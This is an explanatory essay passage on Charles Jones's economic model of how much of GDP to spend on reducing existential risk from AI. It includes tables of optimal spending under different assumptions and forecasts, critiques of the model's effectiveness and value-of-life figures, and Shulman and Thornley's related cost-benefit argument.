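The economist Charles Jones has estimated the size of the whole budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the danger as a one-time chance that everyone dies at the end of a period of about ten years. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption now and precautions that raise the chance of staying alive. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

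s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

"Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a cautious effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk, spending 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP each year would be worthwhile.

In a fuller calculation, Jones assumes that precautions can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. These assumptions lead to much larger budgets. The table shows how the best amount to spend changes when one assumption is changed.

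| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Precautions can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people also count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

A nearer danger calls for more spending each year but less in total. The total is about 85% of one year's GDP with 5 years to prepare, and about 200% with 20 years.

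Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

The model covers extinction but extends easily to smaller disasters, because the typical person in it cares only about their own chance of dying. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it is a tenth of the probability that it happens. With the baseline values, the best amount to spend on prevention is zero when a person's risk of death over the decade is below about 0.24%. The table applies this to forecasts for 2027 to 2036, interpolated between the published dates.

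| Forecast | Chance of a catastrophe | Best spending if a tenth die | Best spending if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.8% | 0% | 13% |
| AIRO's AI models | 2.1% | 0% | 24% |
| Metaculus users | 3.8% | 5% | 30% |

With LEAP's forecast, optimal spending in the model is zero unless the average catastrophe kills about 30% of humanity or more. These zeros depend heavily on the baseline, because cheap precautions could still be worthwhile and the model omits survivors' loss of family and livelihoods. The table shows that the number of deaths matters as much as the probability. Two people who accept LEAP's 0.8% could differ by a tenth of the economy on how much to spend, because one expects a pandemic with many survivors and the other expects extinction.

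However, nobody knows how effective the spending would be. Jones's guess that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk is not based on data, and no researcher has shown how spending could reduce the chance of losing control of AI by even 1%. Safety work also needs people with rare skills, so if the United States spent 8.1% of its GDP, or more than $2 trillion a year, most of the money would probably go to higher salaries or useless projects.

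Jones supports the estimate by comparing it with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The loss also came largely from people avoiding a danger they could see around them, which is quite different from paying for protection against one that may never come.

The value of life is another weak point. Economists mostly infer the $10 million from how much money people pay or accept for small changes in risk, such as taking a slightly more dangerous job, and the figure may not hold for a 1% chance that everyone dies at once. Jones tries $5 million, which lowers the baseline from 15.8% to 8.3%. He also models a single typical person, which leaves out the political problem that each country may rely on others to pay. Jones recognizes a similar problem with AI companies, whose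 choices put other people at risk, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

The model also assumes that AI will be developed. Delaying a dangerous system might be cheaper than making it safe, but it would postpone medical advances too. In an earlier paper, Jones found that people might accept fairly large risks if AI also lowered ordinary mortality. 'The AI Dilemma', an essay that extends that earlier model, adds the option of pausing AI deployment to work on safety and allows for some economic growth without advanced AI. That growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people give up less by waiting.

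Shulman and Thornley reach the same broad conclusion as Jones without relying on his figures. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if the analysis counts only people alive today. They reject basing policy on the welfare of all future generations, because that would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which no democratic government could demand.

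The case for spending more than governments do now is therefore much stronger than the case for spending any particular share of GDP. Even 1% of US GDP would be nearly $300 billion a year, surely many times what anyone spends on AI safety today. The best amount depends heavily on how well precautions work, so a sensible government would start with those whose effects it can measure, such as DNA screening, and spend more on the ones that prove effective.
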